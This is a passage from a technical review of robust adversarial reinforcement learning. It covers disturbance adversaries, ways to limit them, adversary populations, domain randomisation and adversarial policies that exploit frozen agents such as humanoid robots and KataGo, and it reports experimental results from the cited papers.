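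In their other simulations, simpler update schemes usually worked when they started from a controller with a norm below 1. They still sometimes failed when the adversary took several updates per turn without reaching its best response. So a good starting point helps every scheme in practice, but the proof covers only the double loop.

### What carries over to neural networks

The analysis can also cover slightly nonlinear systems, because the disturbance may be any function of the state and so can represent the error from treating such a system as linear. But the dynamics of a robot falling over are more than slightly nonlinear. A reviewer pointed out in the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2020) that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice, and asked why an engineer who knows A, B and C would not use classical robust control instead.

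Later research has relaxed some of the assumptions about what the engineer knows:

- Kaiqing Zhang, Xiangyuan Zhang and colleagues learned robust linear controllers from sampled runs of the system and bounded how many samples the method needs.
- *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) proved that a related double-loop method ends up near the best controller even when its updates contain small errors.
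- *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) learns the unknown dynamics while the game is under way, provided that the inputs keep varying enough to reveal them.

All three results are still about linear systems.

The proof relies on several properties that don't hold for neural networks. In the linear game, any pair of policies at which both gradients are zero is an equilibrium, but this isn't true of neural networks in general. The inner loop has to find the adversary's best response, but deep reinforcement learning only finds a good one, and finding even that after every small update would take a lot of computation. There is also no simple formula for the H-infinity norm of a walking robot controlled by a neural network, so an engineer can't easily check whether a starting policy is safe.

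The two failures don't carry over exactly to RARL either. RARL limits the adversary's force but doesn't penalise it, so the protagonist can't gain reward from the adversary's effort. And if we capped the force in the linear example, no disturbance could make the state grow without bound under K = −4.6. But a RARL protagonist can still come to depend on a frozen adversary, and a policy that works without disturbances may still be a bad place to start.

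Deep reinforcement learning adds another problem, because each policy learns from the states it visits. If the adversary knocks a walker over within a few steps, the walker collects plenty of data about falling and very little about walking. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that a simulated walker trained with RARL followed this pattern, spending much of its time low, tilted and nearly motionless. The paper also proposes the most recent of four remedies.

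### Constraining both players

Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, start from the observation that on a system that is hard to balance, learning to knock it over is easier than learning to control it. Their remedy borrows the idea of dissipation from control theory. They assign each state a number F that works like stored energy, and require that a disturbance of a given size can raise F by only a limited amount:

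expected change in F ≤ ½·(λ²·‖w‖ − ‖r‖)

Here ‖w‖ is the size of the disturbance, ‖r‖ is the size of the reward, and λ sets how strict the limit is. A neural network learns F during training. Breaking the limit lowers both players' objectives. This penalty steers the protagonist towards stability and discourages the adversary from attacks that destroy it.

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with 100 combinations of altered body masses, using seven seeds. They counted a combination as a success if the robot failed in less than 2% of episodes. One comparison method trained on random masses from the same range as the test.

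| Training | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 59.2% | 36.3% | 66.7% | 14.6% |
| RARL | 72.8% | 40.6% | 82.5% | 20.4% |
| Random masses | 78.0% | 33.3% | 84.3% | 22.0% |
| Dissipation constraint | 77.1% | 44.1% | 87.3% | 38.4% |

The constrained method beat RARL on all four robots, and on three of them it also beat training on the test range itself. A further experiment tested instability more directly by raising the adversary's maximum force. On the two pendulums, RARL's results collapsed once the force passed a certain level, while the constrained method withstood stronger adversaries. Force made little difference on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, both methods' results rose and fell with no clear trend.

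The experiments support the method better than the theory does. The theorem behind the constraint requires F to be at least zero everywhere, but Zhai and colleagues train the network to predict the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average and is, by definition, often negative. The constraint is therefore best understood as a useful penalty that does not guarantee stability.

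They also flew a real quadcopter with a policy trained in simulation. It followed commands more closely than a conventional controller in pitch and roll, but less closely in yaw. The flights show that such a policy can work on hardware, but they did not include a RARL policy for comparison.

### Adding noise to the learning

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, address a different difficulty, which is that gradient methods can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. They illustrate it with a game in which one player picks θ to maximise a score and the other picks ω to minimise it, both between −2 and 2:

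f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω

The equilibrium is at θ = ω = 0, where the score is 0. If both players start at 1 and follow their gradients in very small steps, they stop at about θ = 1.37 and ω = 0.37, where the score is −0.25 and both gradients are zero. The minimising player cannot lower the score by changing ω, but the maximising player has reached the worst possible θ against that ω. Any change in θ would raise the score, but the gradient is zero because the score is at a minimum. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient methods always get stuck in this way when θω starts above 0.5.

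Kamalaruban and colleagues add random noise to every update of the policies' parameters, a technique called Langevin dynamics. The noise gets the players out of such traps. In theory, each player then learns a probability distribution over policies, called a mixed strategy, instead of one fixed policy. The researchers claim that this makes training more stable, but not that mixed strategies are a better goal.

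They tested the method on eight simulated robots with altered masses and friction, using five seeds. The adversary supplied 10% of each motor command rather than pushing the robot. Training with noise generally produced more robust policies than ordinary gradient updates, including on the pendulum, where an earlier method with the same kind of adversary had failed. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since they chose the best of 24 noise settings for their own method and the best of six for the others.

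They also trained policies with the noise but no adversary, and these did about as well as, or better than, policies trained against an adversary without noise. The noise may therefore improve robustness in some way that has little to do with escaping traps in the game.

### Starting with a random adversary

A third approach gives the protagonist time to learn the task before it meets a capable adversary. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), Reddi, Tölle and colleagues control how well the adversary plays with a number called the temperature. The adversary chooses each action with a probability proportional to

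exp(−J / temperature)

where J is the return the protagonist would get after that action. Suppose one push would lower the protagonist's return by 10 compared with another. At a temperature of 100, the adversary picks the more harmful push 52% of the time, which is close to chance. At 10 it does so 73% of the time, and at 1 almost always. Economists call this kind of imperfect play bounded rationality.

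QARL starts training at a high temperature and lowers it step by step, but only while the protagonist's return stays above a set threshold. By the end, the adversary plays as well as it can, as in RARL.

Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on 15 simulated tasks with ten seeds each. They measured return against an adversary newly trained to defeat the finished policy, and return without an adversary under altered conditions such as mass and friction. Compared with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm trained without an adversary, QARL scored 4% higher against the new adversary and 49% higher under altered conditions. RARL scored 6% lower and 10% higher, respectively, and the Langevin method scored 17% lower and 20% higher.

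They also tried a more obvious curriculum, which gradually raises the adversary's maximum force on the same kind of automatic schedule. It scored 15% lower than SAC on the first measure and 3% lower on the second, so an easy start is not enough by itself. The difference between the curricula may arise because a random adversary with full force exposes the protagonist to large disturbances from the beginning, which a skilled adversary with little force cannot do.

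In a maze where the adversary could blow wind at a four-legged robot, RARL converged to a poor policy and did not solve the task. The robot trained with QARL learned to brace one leg against the ground while moving the others, and could resist wind four times as strong as in training.

### Sparing a protagonist that is about to fall

The method that Wu and colleagues propose, called RACER, builds on QARL and makes two changes. One is to the adversary's reward:

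adversary's reward = −(protagonist's reward + risk)

The risk is a number that rises as the protagonist gets closer to failing. For the walker, it increases when the torso drops below a set height, tilts too far or moves too fast. The adversary loses reward as the risk rises, so it has less incentive to push a robot that is already falling. When Wu and colleagues instead encouraged attacks in risky states, the walker learned much less and its training became erratic.

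RACER's other change is a small penalty for differences between the estimates of its two critics, the networks that estimate how much return an action will bring. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate the return. Under attack, the two estimates can differ widely, and always using the lower one then underestimates the return.

Wu and colleagues trained each method on four tasks with five seeds, froze the protagonists and trained a new adversary against each one. The table gives the average return and the standard deviation across seeds:

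| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| Langevin noise | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but with five seeds and spreads this wide, most of the gaps could be due to chance. The critic penalty results are also irregular. In tests under altered conditions, a penalty weight of 0.0001 improved the average on all four tasks, while 0.001 lowered it on all four. A real effect would normally change more smoothly with the weight.

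The table also partly tests the earlier remedies. QARL, which clearly beat RARL in its own evaluation, scores slightly below RARL on Walker-Run and Hopper-Stand. The Langevin method trails RARL on all four tasks, but this comparison is less direct because its adversary acted through the robot's own motors, while the adversaries of the other three methods applied outside forces. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Reddi and colleagues tested the dissipation constraint. There is good evidence that an unrestrained adversary can spoil training, but much weaker evidence about which remedy works best.

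Restraining the adversary may also have drawbacks. If the adversary backs off when the protagonist is close to falling, the protagonist gets less practice at recovering. There are also fewer near-failures for an engineer who might want to study them or use them to train a safety critic.

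## What should the adversary be allowed to do?

An adversary can only find failures it can cause. For example, one that only pushes on a walker's feet won't show what happens when a joint sensor is slightly wrong. Before training, the engineer therefore has to choose the disturbance channel, which is the part of the system the adversary can change, and set the disturbance budget. Researchers have tried five main channels.

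### External forces

RARL uses the most direct channel. The next state depends on the protagonist's action a and on a force w, which the adversary chooses up to a fixed limit:

s′ ~ P(· | s, a, w), where |w| ≤ w_max

The adversary can apply an external force to the robot's body. The protagonist may be unable to cancel this force directly because it doesn't pass through the robot's motors. External forces are well suited to modeling gusts, knocks and errors in contact forces, but the simulator must be able to apply them at the chosen point.

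### Altered actions

An adversary that changes the robot's commands needs no such control of the simulator. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study two versions. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with probability α at each step, so the executed action comes from a mixture of the two policies:

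π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α)·π(a | s) + α·π̄(a | s)

In the second, the robot always carries out a weighted blend of the protagonist's action a and the adversary's action ā:

executed action = (1 − α)·a + α·ā

Suppose α is 0.1, the protagonist commands full power forwards (+1) and the adversary commands full power backwards (−1). With replacement, the motor runs fully forwards in about nine steps out of ten and fully backwards in the rest. With blending, it runs at 0.8 in every step. Both average 0.8, but Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push and blending to a constant force, such as extra weight.

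Replacement is also the easier game to solve, because the protagonist always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas with blending it may have to randomise. In tests on the hopper, replacement worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the results of blending changed erratically with the training settings.

On most of the simulated robots, both versions beat ordinary training even when nothing disturbed the robot. On the inverted pendulum, though, replacement did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for a balancing task, or because Tessler and colleagues had tuned the settings on the hopper. Lee and Lee found a similar problem on their single pendulum in 2026. With no disturbance, replacement had a cost of 4.24 and blending 8.17, about 7 and 13 times the cost of ordinary training.

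Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, tried this channel on a real robot claw that had to turn an object through 180 degrees. They added the adversary's command to the protagonist's, scaled by α, and used α = 0.6 in training. The table gives success rates over 50 attempts:

| Disturbance on the joints | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
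|---|---|---|
| Adversary, α = 0.5 | 2% | 86% |
| Adversary, α = 0.8 | 0% | 4% |
| Random noise, α = 0.8 | 82% | 94% |
| Random noise, α = 1.0 | 38% | 92% |

Against an adversary, the protection disappeared soon after α passed its training value. Against random noise, it lasted well beyond that point.

### Physical parameters

The adversary can also set properties of the simulated world, such as friction, mass or the position of a wall. If θ stands for these settings and Θ for the range that the engineer permits, then

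s′ ~ P(· | s, a, θ), where θ ∈ Θ

The adversary may choose θ once per episode or change it at every step. In the aircraft study by Marquis and colleagues, the adversary changed the aerodynamic coefficients during flight. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), the adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time. The agent has to find the goal with a limited field of view.

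This channel represents errors in the model most directly, but it covers only the properties that the engineer thought to make adjustable.

### Observations

An observation adversary leaves the world alone and changes the numbers that the policy receives. If s is the true state and ŝ the altered reading, then

a ~ π(· | ŝ), where |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the state

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained adversaries to attack fixed victims by falsifying their observations. The adversary's action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the victim's, so a standard algorithm can train it without access to the victim's network.

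Errors chosen by a trained adversary did far more harm than random errors of the same maximum size. On HalfCheetah, an ordinary policy earned a reward of 7117 with correct readings, 5486 with random errors, and −660 with the adversary's errors, which made the robot run backwards.

Zhang and colleagues also produced such a failure without a neural network, although these failures are often blamed on the irregular behaviour of networks. They solved a small grid world exactly, then let an adversary misreport the agent's position by one square. The adversary could repeatedly steer the agent into a trap. A policy that remembered earlier readings almost eliminated the problem, since a single reading no longer determined its action.

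They then trained both players in alternation, a method they call ATLA. Their strongest version gave the policy a memory and penalised it for changing its action sharply after a small change in the reading. The table compares its return with that of ordinary training, both with correct readings and under the most damaging of six kinds of attack:

| Robot | Ordinary, correct readings | Ordinary, attacked | ATLA, correct readings | ATLA, attacked |
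|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 636 | 3291 | 1772 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 1086 | 3842 | 3239 |
| Ant | 5687 | −872 | 5359 | 3765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | −660 | 6157 | 4806 |

Training against the adversary accounts for only part of the improvement. On Ant, alternating training alone raised the return under attack to just 33. Adding memory raised it to 716, and adding the penalty raised it to 3765. Much of the Ant agent's weakness therefore seems to have come from the network's sensitivity to small input changes, which the penalty directly addresses.

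A return measured under attack is also only an upper limit on the worst-case return, because a better attacker may exist. Later in 2021, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* introduced an attacker called PA-AD and reported that it lowered the reward further than the attacker of Zhang and colleagues in most of the simulated robot tasks, and by a wide margin on Ant, whose state has 111 numbers. PA-AD needs knowledge of the victim's network, which a tester usually has but an outsider may not.

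More recent agents can be harder to attack through their observations. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that acts from camera images and keeps a running summary of what has happened. They had full access to the network and could change each pixel value by up to 24 on a scale of 0 to 255. On a walking task, their best attack reduced the reward by 26%, from 952 to about 704. An older attack that treats each image separately reduced it by less than 2%. Wang and colleagues attribute this resistance to the agent's memory, which dilutes isolated errors. Memory also helped in the ATLA experiments, although the tasks and attack limits were different.

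### Another robot in the workspace

The remaining channel gives the adversary a body of its own. Jian and colleagues placed two robot arms at a table. The protagonist had to pick up a block and move it to a target, while the other arm tried to prevent this. The simulator's full command is the two arms' actions side by side:

a = [â, ā]

There is no scale factor α here, because Jian and colleagues saw no good reason to weaken the second arm.

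The adversary learned two main tactics. If the block started near its own arm, it pushed the block off the table. If the block started near the protagonist, it stretched its arm across the protagonist's path. An ordinary policy succeeded in about 30% of attempts against this adversary, and an adversarially trained one in about 50%. When the second arm moved at random, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in just over 64% of attempts, slightly fewer than the ordinary policy did.

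Both tactics are physically possible. A careless co-worker might block the protagonist by accident, but a person is less likely to knock every block off the table on purpose. Once the blocks are on the floor, the protagonist cannot complete the task, however good its policy is.

### Why an adversary without limits teaches nothing

Suppose the adversary can always reduce the return to zero, whatever the protagonist does. The worst case is then zero for every policy:

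min over ν of V(μ, ν) = 0 for every μ

The minimax objective then no longer prefers any policy to any other. Even before this point, a strong adversary can destabilise the training.

Dennis and colleagues trained a hopper robot against an adversary that added torques to its joints. Over 300 training iterations, they raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own. At full strength, the adversary drove the reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. In maze tasks, an adversary rewarded only for the agent's failure could wall off the goal.

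A less extreme adversary can still prepare an agent for the wrong conditions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a helicopter controller whose adversary can set physically impossible parameters. The controller then has to sacrifice performance in real conditions to do better in conditions that can't occur.

### Ways to limit the adversary

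The simplest limit is a cap on the disturbance's size, such as w_max, α or ε. It is easy to apply, but it doesn't restrict how the disturbance changes over time, so the adversary can push at full strength to the left in one step and to the right in the next.

A limit on increments prevents this. The adversary adjusts the current disturbance d by a small amount Δ at each step:

d_{t+1} = d_t + Δ_t, where |Δ_t| ≤ δ and |d_{t+1}| ≤ d_max

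If d_max is 10 and δ is 1, the adversary needs 20 steps to go from a full push in one direction to a full push in the other. Marquis and colleagues similarly restricted their aircraft adversary.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues, 2026) used bounded increments in a simplified lunar landing simulation. The adversary controlled an outside force, thrust misalignment and a loss of engine efficiency. It received a reward only at the end of the flight, equal to the lander's distance from the landing pad.

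Although the lander had already trained on random disturbances with the same size limits, the adversary found sequences that clearly reduced the lander's precision. Random draws seldom produce such sequences, because many disturbances in a row have to fit together. After further training against the adversary, the lander coped better with strong disturbances but lost some precision under mild ones. The lander's inputs included the current disturbances, which is information a real lander might not have.

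#### The cost-to-disturbance ratio

Lee and Lee keep a cap but also make the adversary's effort count against it. Their objective divides the total cost of the episode by the total squared size of the disturbance:

J = J₁ / J₂, where J₁ = E[ Σ γᵗ·cost_t ] and J₂ = E[ Σ γᵗ·‖w_t‖² ]

The controller tries to lower this ratio and the adversary tries to raise it. The idea comes from the H-infinity norm, but this version carries no guarantee of robustness. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, and for small changes

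change in ln J = (change in J₁)/J₁ − (change in J₂)/J₂

The adversary therefore gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost rises by a greater percentage than the squared disturbance. Doubling every push quadruples J₂, so it helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples.

As defined, the ratio would also reward an adversary for doing almost nothing, because small errors in the starting position always cause some cost, and dividing that cost by a tiny disturbance gives a huge number. Lee and Lee add 1 to the divisors in the training updates to avoid dividing by values near zero, which also weakens this incentive.

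On the double pendulum under a constant force of 4, the method's cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, and the pendulum fell in only 8% of episodes. At a force of 6, more than the adversary could apply in training, it fell in 78%. On the easier single pendulum, the method's cost was 1.91 without a disturbance and 34.14 under the largest force, both worse than ordinary training. Lee and Lee suggest that the ratio helps most where an unrestrained adversary would do the most damage to training.

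#### Paying for regret

Dennis and colleagues change what the adversary earns. Their method, PAIRED, adds a third learner called the antagonist, which attempts the same task in the same environment as the protagonist. The adversary's reward is the difference between their returns:

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

Suppose the adversary can build four mazes, with these returns:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
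|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short path with one turn | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long winding path | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An adversary that only minimised the protagonist's return would do equally well with the first, third and fourth mazes. An adversary rewarded for regret gets nothing for the impossible maze and does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns the short path, the adversary has to build a harder maze, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's skill.

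Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. In the Labyrinth maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against an ordinary adversary and none for agents trained on random obstacles. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. On the hopper, PAIRED agents also coped better with changes in mass and friction than agents trained against the ordinary adversary at full strength.

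Regret depends on how good the antagonist is. If the antagonist also fails in a solvable maze, the adversary gets no reward for it, just as if the maze were impossible. Like the other three limits, regret also doesn't account for likelihood, so the adversary gets the same reward for a solvable maze whether the agent will meet many like it or none.

### Training against several adversaries

A single adversary may not explore everything its budget allows, even if the budget is well chosen. RARL's adversary keeps learning so that the protagonist can't overfit to a fixed pattern of pushes, but the adversary's behaviour is still predictable at any stage of training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or south. The robot can learn to counter the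 current wind without learning to handle wind from the opposite direction.

Adding ordinary randomness to the adversary doesn't solve the problem. If the wind varies from step to step around zero, the robot learns that gusts cancel out but still gets no practice with a strong wind that lasts for a whole walk and could come from either side.

Vinitsky and colleagues instead train n adversaries at once and pick one at random for each episode. The protagonist maximises its average return:

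(1/n)·[ R(μ, ν₁) + R(μ, ν₂) + … + R(μ, νₙ) ]

Each adversary is trained to lower the return in its own episodes. If the protagonist overcompensates for one adversary, another can lower the return by pushing the other way. Nothing explicitly makes the adversaries differ, apart from their random starting parameters and the randomness of training.

To check for overfitting, the researchers swapped adversaries between separate training runs. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against their own but far worse against those from other runs. Policies trained against three held up in both cases. They then tested all the policies without adversaries, on eight tasks that gave different parts of the robot's body different friction. The table shows the average return over ten seeds, with a column for policies trained on random masses and friction:

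| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Training against three adversaries worked better than training against one on every robot, though only slightly on Ant. On the hopper, the test return rose with the number of adversaries up to three and then tended to fall, perhaps because each adversary had fewer episodes to learn from.

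Dong and colleagues argue that averaging over the whole population pays too little attention to the dangerous adversaries, while training only against the worst one makes the protagonist too cautious. Their adversarial herd is a compromise. At each iteration, they measure the protagonist's return against all m adversaries and train it on the k that harm it most:

(1/k)·(sum of R(μ, νᵢ) over the k worst adversaries)

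Setting k = m gives the population method, and k = 1 gives the worst case alone. In their experiments, the adversaries pushed the robot as in RARL. After training, they froze each policy and trained ten new adversaries against it. The table gives normalised returns without a disturbance and against these new adversaries:

| Test | No adversary | One | Population | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
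| Hopper, attacked | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, attacked | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d, attacked | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Training against the herd produced the policies that were most robust under attack on all three robots, although the Walker2d results varied widely between runs. The herd may not solve the problem of implausible adversaries, though. Dong and colleagues select the k most harmful adversaries and average over them, which dilutes the effect of one implausible adversary but doesn't help if all k are implausible.

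### When an adversary beats randomisation

The main alternative to an adversary is *domain randomisation*, in which the engineer draws the physical parameters at random for each episode and trains for the best average return. It is simpler and works well when the engineer knows what will vary and by how much. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, it gave the best results on the hopper and Ant, with ranges that matched the test values. On the single pendulum in the 2026 study, training on random masses gave a cost of 11.78 under the least favourable masses, compared with 16.67 for the ratio method, and ordinary training did worse than either.

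But training with changing masses made the same policy worse at resisting pushes. Under the largest sideways force, its cost was 53.59, almost twice that of the policy from ordinary training.

Randomisation can also fail within the training range. On HalfCheetah, Vinitsky and colleagues drew the friction coefficient from 0.1 to 0.9, and the resulting policy did well on slippery ground but poorly elsewhere. It averaged 3864 over that range, while a policy trained without variation averaged 5659. Training had therefore settled on a poor solution, since a better one existed. When they changed the range to 0.5 to 1.5, randomisation became the most robust method.

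An adversary has an advantage over random sampling when the dangerous cases have a structure that random draws seldom produce. Randomly placed obstacles almost never form a maze, and independent disturbances rarely combine to push a lander steadily off course.

A stricter comparison applies the learned and random disturbances through the same channel. For the double pendulum, Lee and Lee trained one policy against random pushes on the same pole that the adversary pushed. At a force of 2, that policy had a cost of 2.54, compared with 0.62 for the policy trained with the ratio method. When they varied the masses instead, the average costs were 1.28 and 0.89, a difference that could be due to chance. RARL's unrestrained adversary had done worse than random pushes under the smaller forces, so a learned adversary was worth the extra trouble here only with a good limit on it, and mainly for the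 kind of disturbance used in training.

### What robustness costs in ordinary conditions

Adversarial training can reduce performance when there is no disturbance, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the task. ATLA's strongest version lowered the undisturbed return by about 14% on Walker2d and HalfCheetah and 6% on Ant, but raised it by 4% on Hopper. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the population method halved the undisturbed return on Walker2d, while the herd method barely reduced it.

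Without a disturbance, the ratio method had three times the cost of ordinary training on the single pendulum but about a thirtieth of the cost on the double pendulum. Ordinary training already solves the single pendulum, so caution only raises the cost. On the double pendulum, ordinary training often ends in a poor policy, and practice against pushes seems to help the controller learn the basic task.

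An engineer who expects mostly mild conditions therefore needs to test in those conditions as well as against an adversary. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues think their lander specialised too much in resisting the adversary. They propose mixing undisturbed, random and adversarial flights throughout training, but have not yet tested whether this restores the lost precision.

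## How can an opponent that plays badly beat a strong agent?

An adversarial policy can beat a strong agent without playing well because it trains to exploit that particular agent, which does not learn in response. Researchers have trained opponents that lie on the ground, or that give away most of a Go board, and still beat well-trained agents. Unlike disturbance adversaries, these opponents can only make legal moves.

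A best response only has to be good against the policy it responds to, so it can be a bad way to play against others. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always show paper, which wins half of the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. Always showing paper is still a terrible way to play in general, because anyone who notices the habit can win every round with scissors.

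### Turning the game into an ordinary learning problem

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, applied this idea to simulated robots. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the adversary's action a and the victim's action b:

s′ ~ T(· | s, a, b)

If the victim draws its actions from a fixed policy π_v, the adversary faces a transition rule that depends only on the state and its own action:

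T_α(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_v(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum averages over the victim's possible actions in state s, weighting each by its probability. The adversary's reward averages out in the same way, so the victim becomes part of the environment. In the rock-paper-scissors example, showing paper earns 1 with probability 0.5, 0 with probability 0.25 and −1 with probability 0.25, for an average of 0.25 per round.

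An attacker who knows the rules of the game still doesn't know T_α, because T_α depends on the victim's policy. The adversary therefore has to learn by playing, and it can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Gleave and colleagues assumed that the adversary could play unlimited games against the victim but could not inspect the victim's network.

A fixed victim is often a realistic assumption, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults. Freezing the model also gives an attacker a target that doesn't change.

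### A blocker that never stands up

The victims were policies that Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018 for simulated contests between two robots. These policies had trained through *self-play*, in which an agent's opponents come from the same training run. Each policy faced randomly chosen older versions of its opponent for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Each adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

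In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched.

The adversary also stayed on the ground when it played goalkeeper in a penalty shoot-out. In sumo wrestling, a player who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won.

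### What makes the runner fall?

The runner's policy takes as input the positions and speeds of its own joints, the contact forces on its body, and the positions of the opponent's joints. The blocker on the ground could therefore affect the runner through these inputs alone, as in the observation attacks, except that here the sensor readings are accurate rather than falsified.

Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation by blinding the runner. They replaced its readings of the opponent's joints with constant values from a typical starting position and left the rest of the policy unchanged. The table gives the share of games won by each blocker:

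| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner to its opponent hurt it against a normal blocker, which it needs to dodge, but raised its success rate against the adversary from 14% to 99%. The adversary's body was in the same place whether or not the runner was blinded, so the adversary can't have won by getting in the way. Extra information never harms an ideal decision-maker, which can always ignore it, but the runner had not learned to ignore misleading information about its opponent.

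Another possible explanation is that the runner fails against any opponent it hasn't met in training. Gleave and colleagues tested this with an opponent that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling. In the penalty shoot-out they won between 30% and 50%, but a goalkeeper wins that game whenever the kicker misses, so even a motionless one has a fair chance.

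The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the activity during games against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how typical the activity was against other opponents. The activity was least typical against the adversary, but almost as unusual against the randomly moving opponent. That opponent hardly ever won outside the penalty shoot-out, so unusual activity alone can't explain the adversary's wins. The adversary had to find the unusual situations that lead the victim to take bad actions, and random movement rarely reaches them.

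The attack was much less effective when the sumo wrestlers were four-legged robots called ants. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, because an ant's joint positions make up only 15 of its opponent's inputs, compared with 24 for a humanoid. An adversary that controls fewer inputs has fewer ways to mislead the victim. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two bodies differ in other ways, such as the ant being harder to topple.

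### Choosing a stronger victim

The humanoid policies could beat a range of opponents but had not mastered their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such weaknesses disappear as agents improve, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. If it chooses moves directly from these probabilities, without searching ahead, it is about as good as a weak professional. Normally it also searches, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches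 before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human once it uses more than 128 visits.

The researchers assumed that the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. With enough computing power, an attacker could train a better Go program than KataGo, and its wins would reveal no particular weakness. To rule this out, the researchers tracked how much computing power the training used and checked whether weak players could beat the adversary.

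### A search that expects mistakes

Go programs like KataGo use a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. On each pass, the program starts from the current position and moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. At each step it picks the move c with the highest score:

score(c) = value(c) + α · prior(c) · √(n − 1) / (1 + n_c)

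Here value(c) is the average evaluation of the positions already searched after move c, and prior(c) is the probability the network gives that move. The search has so far covered n positions from the current point, n_c of them after move c. The last term therefore favours moves that the search has explored less, and the constant α sets how strongly.

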